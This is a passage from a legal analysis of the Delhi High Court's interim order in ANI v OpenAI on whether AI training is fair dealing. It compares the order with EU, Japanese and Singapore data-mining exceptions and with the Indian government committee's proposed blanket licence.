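ANI also asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times if training is fair dealing. OpenAI may be paying for distribution, which it needs permission for whatever the law on training. Srivastava reports ANI as saying that the licences cover both training and showing articles to users. A licence may also give OpenAI access to paywalled text or avoid a lawsuit. ANI would probably need to see the contracts to show that OpenAI pays for training in particular.

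Verma concludes from the same deals that the order creates a two-tier world in which OpenAI pays Western publishers and takes Indian content for free. But Justice Bansal's reading of Section 52 does not depend on a publisher's nationality, so a developer could use it against the Financial Times as easily as against ANI. The order may still widen the gap between Western and Indian publishers in practice, because Indian publishers are more likely to depend on Indian courts for bargaining power.

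The Division Bench may never rule on fair dealing, because the refusal of an interim injunction also rests on other grounds and Indian appeal courts are usually reluctant to interfere with a judge's discretion over such orders. Justice Bansal's account of private use would then stand without review by a higher court. If the Bench does interpret the private-use clause, other judges in Delhi will probably give its reading more weight than his, even at the interim stage.

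### OpenAI's challenge

OpenAI won in July but has challenged part of the order. In a filing of 21 November, it asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law does not cover training on servers abroad, according to Reuters' *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). (Reuters owns 26 per cent of ANI.) OpenAI disputes the finding that its overseas server was only the "terminal step" of the copying, as the law firm AZB & Partners (2026) describes it. OpenAI argues that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright. ANI says that training starts when OpenAI takes content from ANI's website in India. It told Reuters that the appeal will test whether a company earning billions of dollars "can shelter behind the fair dealing exception".

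If OpenAI succeeds, that exception will matter much less to OpenAI. Mint's *Can Indian publishers sue OpenAI over ChatGPT training?* (2026) points out that Indian publishers could find it harder to sue in India over training abroad. A company with American servers would not need Section 52 for its training copies, but an Indian start-up with servers in Bengaluru still would. The dispute over private use would then mostly concern domestic developers, who would have to meet conditions that their largest foreign competitors could avoid.

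By 6 December 2026, the day after the scheduled hearing, no news report of its outcome had appeared.

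## Was this a question for the court or for Parliament?

Chaitanya Kumar Verma ends his article in Bar and Bench by asking whether the order is interpretation or "legislation by another name". He thinks Justice Bansal did the work of Parliament and a government committee when he used updating construction to bring training under "research". On this view, a country has to choose whether developers may train on copyrighted works for free, must pay for them, or must leave out the works of owners who object. That choice determines who bears the cost of a new industry, and Verma points out that the European Union, Japan and Singapore made it by statute.

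### What the three statutes allow

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The directive has two exceptions for it. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Owners cannot opt out of this exception, but an ordinary commercial developer does not qualify for it.

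*The New Copyright Directive* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2019) explains that anyone can rely on Article 4 for any purpose, including profit. Miners must have lawful access to the works, which includes anything freely available online, and they may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, for example in a machine-readable form on a website. EU lawmakers evidently thought that Article 4 covers AI training, because the AI Act they passed in 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

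The EU therefore gave scientists a stronger exception than it gave companies. Justice Bansal treated a company's training as research and attached no opt-out to the exception, so OpenAI received an exception close to the one the directive reserves for universities.

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work as far as necessary when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. It names data analysis as an example. It does not bar commercial use, require lawful access or let owners opt out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as an example of such prejudice. The Japanese legislature thus enacted a rule very close to the "non-expressive use" argument that OpenAI and Scaria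 put to Justice Bansal, which he did not adopt.

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, sets more detailed conditions. A person may copy a work for computational data analysis, which includes using it as an example to improve how a computer program functions. The person may not use the copy for anything else, and may supply it to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research. Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore* lists five conditions, which also include lawful access. Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes that commercial use is allowed and that a contract cannot exclude the exception.

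| Rule | Commercial developers | Lawful access | Opt-out for owners | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | not covered | required | no | scientific research by listed institutions |
| EU, Article 4 | covered | required | yes | copies kept only as long as mining requires |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | covered | no express condition | no | no purpose of enjoying the work; no unreasonable prejudice to the owner |
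| Singapore, Section 244 | covered | required | no | no other use; restricted sharing |
| The Delhi order | covered | not required, though ANI's articles were free to read | none | closed storage; training only; no proven market harm; public benefit |

OpenAI might well have defeated the training claim under any of the three commercial exceptions. ANI's articles were free to read on its website, which would normally satisfy a lawful-access condition, and ANI had not blocked crawlers. ANI would have had a better case under Article 4 if it had reserved its rights in another suitable way. Verma's objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about who set the conditions than about the outcome.

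The comparison with Singapore best supports leaving the question to Parliament. Justice Bansal relied on closed storage and training-only use, which are close to two of the conditions in Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, but he had no lawful-access condition to apply. In Singapore, a user may not get round a paywall or breach a database's terms of use to obtain material, Trina Ha of the country's intellectual property office told Asia IP in *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*. Technology companies later asked for permission to bypass access controls for data analysis, but the government refused, partly to encourage a market in licences for training data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An Indian judge cannot add a lawful-access condition to a clause that lacks one just because it would be good policy. Fitting training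 into an old exception can therefore give developers the permission without the safeguards that lawmakers elsewhere attached to it.

But the foreign statutes do not show that courts have no role. European lawmakers wanted an express exception for legal certainty, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, and they kept an older exception for temporary copies for any mining it already covered. A legislature may pass a clear rule without believing that existing law forbids the conduct. Verma also leaves out the United States, where judges are deciding the question under a fair-use provision that Congress enacted in 1976.

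The American example applies only partly to India, because India's list of purposes gives judges less freedom to decide which uses qualify. But the Indian Act does not define fairness, and judges there have at least as much freedom as American judges to decide what is fair.

A statute would not end the arguments either. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) examines, among other matters, whether Singapore's statutory exception should extend to outsourced analysis and how it applies across borders. The cross-border question is close to the dispute over OpenAI's American servers.

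### What the Indian government's committee proposed

DPIIT, the department responsible for copyright, set up an eight-member committee in April 2025 to consider whether the Act could deal with generative AI. Its members include Ramanujan, one of the two experts who assisted the court, and Ameet Datta, who represented the news publishers and the music industry in ANI's suit. DPIIT released the first part of the committee's working paper on 8 December 2025, while Justice Bansal was still hearing arguments.

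The committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence, as LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reported. A developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed without asking the owner, who could not refuse. The developer would start paying royalties when it commercialised its system. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

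*Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India*, by the Indian intellectual-property firm BananaIP, explains how royalties would reach copyright owners. The rates would depend on AI companies' revenues. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties and pass them to copyright societies, which would pay individual owners. BananaIP objects that authors in fields without a working society might receive nothing. It would prefer a clear exception for training, together with a statutory right for authors and creators.

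The committee rejected the other main options. It thought free training would weaken the incentive to create, so people would eventually produce too little new work. As Deccan Herald's *A Middle Road to AI Copyright and Creator Rights* summarises the reasoning, an opt-out would make models worse if many owners used it. If few did, because they lacked the knowledge or technical means, most would go unpaid. Voluntary licences would require so many negotiations that only the richest developers could afford them.

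The committee was more cautious in describing existing law. According to *DPIIT's Attempt at Bridging AI Training and Copyright* (2025), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, the committee found that the Act has no clear exception for text and data mining or AI training. It regarded fair dealing as narrow and uncertain, and thought that expanding it would not help much because developers would still have to wait for a court to examine their particular cases (Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*). But the committee did not conclusively decide whether fair dealing already covers training, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

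Justice Bansal's finding therefore contradicts the committee's view of the law less directly than the two outcomes might suggest. The case also supports the committee's concern about uncertainty, because OpenAI waited 20 months for an answer that was provisional and specific to its own facts.

*A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper* (Agrawal, 2026) argues that the committee designed a remedy without first establishing that training is a wrong under existing law. (One of the lawyers who appeared for Flux Labs, on OpenAI's side, is also named Akshat Agrawal.) The order strengthens his point for now, because developers who can rely on fair dealing owe nothing for their training copies. But the order does not prevent Parliament from creating a new right to payment. In 2012, Parliament gave lyricists and composers a right to royalties that film and music producers had to share with them.

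### One licence or many?

The order comes closest to open policy-making at paragraph 268, where Justice Bansal wrote that it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required "licenses from multiple sources". Thyagarajan contrasts this with the DPIIT committee's plan, under which developers would pay. But the committee also thought that developers could not reasonably negotiate with every owner, so it proposed a single licence with a single payment. Justice Bansal's argument in paragraph 268 is against many separate licences, and he gives no reason there to reject a blanket licence like the one the committee proposed.

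The judge did not mention the plan at this point. He was deciding whether to grant an injunction, and had already finished his fair-dealing analysis at paragraph 256. The remark is therefore not one of his reasons for treating training as private use or research, and someone who rejects his economics could still accept his reading of Section 52. Thyagarajan rightly notes that, even after this ruling, AI training may still require a licence in some cases.

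The economic claim in paragraph 268 has little support. Scaria and the Broadband India Forum had warned about the burden of licensing, but Justice Bansal cited no figures on what licences cost or what developers can afford. The organisations that intervened could argue only the legal issues, so they could not supply evidence on the market. OpenAI has also signed licences with several news publishers while continuing to build models. Those deals show that "multiple sources" is too broad, though they do not show that OpenAI could reach an agreement with every blogger and novelist on the web.

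At least in principle, a government committee is better placed than a judge to collect such evidence. *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption* (Fazal, 2026) reports that broadcasters doubted this committee had done so. They complained that nobody on it represented copyright owners in film, television, radio or news, and said no market failure justified taking away their right to refuse. They cited an industry estimate that the world market for licensed training data was worth about 2.62 billion US dollars in 2024. News publishers had a fuller hearing in the Delhi High Court, where their association made submissions through senior counsel.

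### Why the judge had to answer

Justice Bansal described his task in two ways. In paragraph 4, he wrote that courts must step in "to fill the gap between advancing technologies and existing laws", which is close to what Verma accuses him of doing. In paragraph 7, he said more modestly that he had to decide the case under the Copyright Act.

The second description is the better justification. ANI sued under the existing Act, and OpenAI raised a defence in it. A judge cannot adjourn a suit until Parliament has a policy on language models. Interpreting "private" and "research" is also ordinary judicial work, even when the answer is worth billions of dollars to an industry.

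A ruling for ANI would have had policy consequences too. If the exception did not cover commercial training, every copyright owner could refuse permission or set a price until Parliament acted. The DPIIT committee had also rejected that system, known as voluntary licensing. Refusing the injunction on narrower grounds would only have left the choice to the trial judge.

Verma could also have cited Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, which Justice Bansal quoted in support of his fairness questions. It makes exceptions to the reproduction right "a matter for legislation". Section 52(1)(a) is legislation, and someone has to interpret it, so the treaty would support the objection only if the judge had gone beyond what the clause can mean. That depends on the dispute over "private use" and "research".

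Parliament can also change the law that a court has applied, as it did when it extended the fair-dealing clause to "any work" after *Chintamani Rao*. It could narrow the clause by excluding commercial training or requiring payment for it.

The strength of that reply depends on how ready Parliament is to act. Public consultation on the working paper was due to close on 6 February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that, by early October, the committee had not met since June and had not finalised the paper. A second paper, promised for February, had not appeared either.

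On 23 July 2026, the day before the order, Scaria and two other law professors wrote to DPIIT that they understood it to be at an "advanced stage" of finalising an amendment to the Act. They asked it to publish the draft well before it went to Parliament. DPIIT had neither published a draft nor confirmed that one existed when BananaIP's *Copyright Act Amendment* reported the letter. Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether the amendment would deal with AI training.

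The order has given publishers a stronger reason than developers to seek a new law, because delay leaves in place a provisional ruling that lets OpenAI train without paying them. Before July, developers had the stronger reason, because they had no ruling that training was lawful. *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (The Legal 500, 2026) points out that no Indian statute specifies whether a publisher's machine-readable refusal has any legal weight. Justice Bansal did not intend to settle national policy in an interim order, but if Parliament does nothing and the appeal court leaves his reasoning alone, the policy in practice will be that developers can train without paying publishers.
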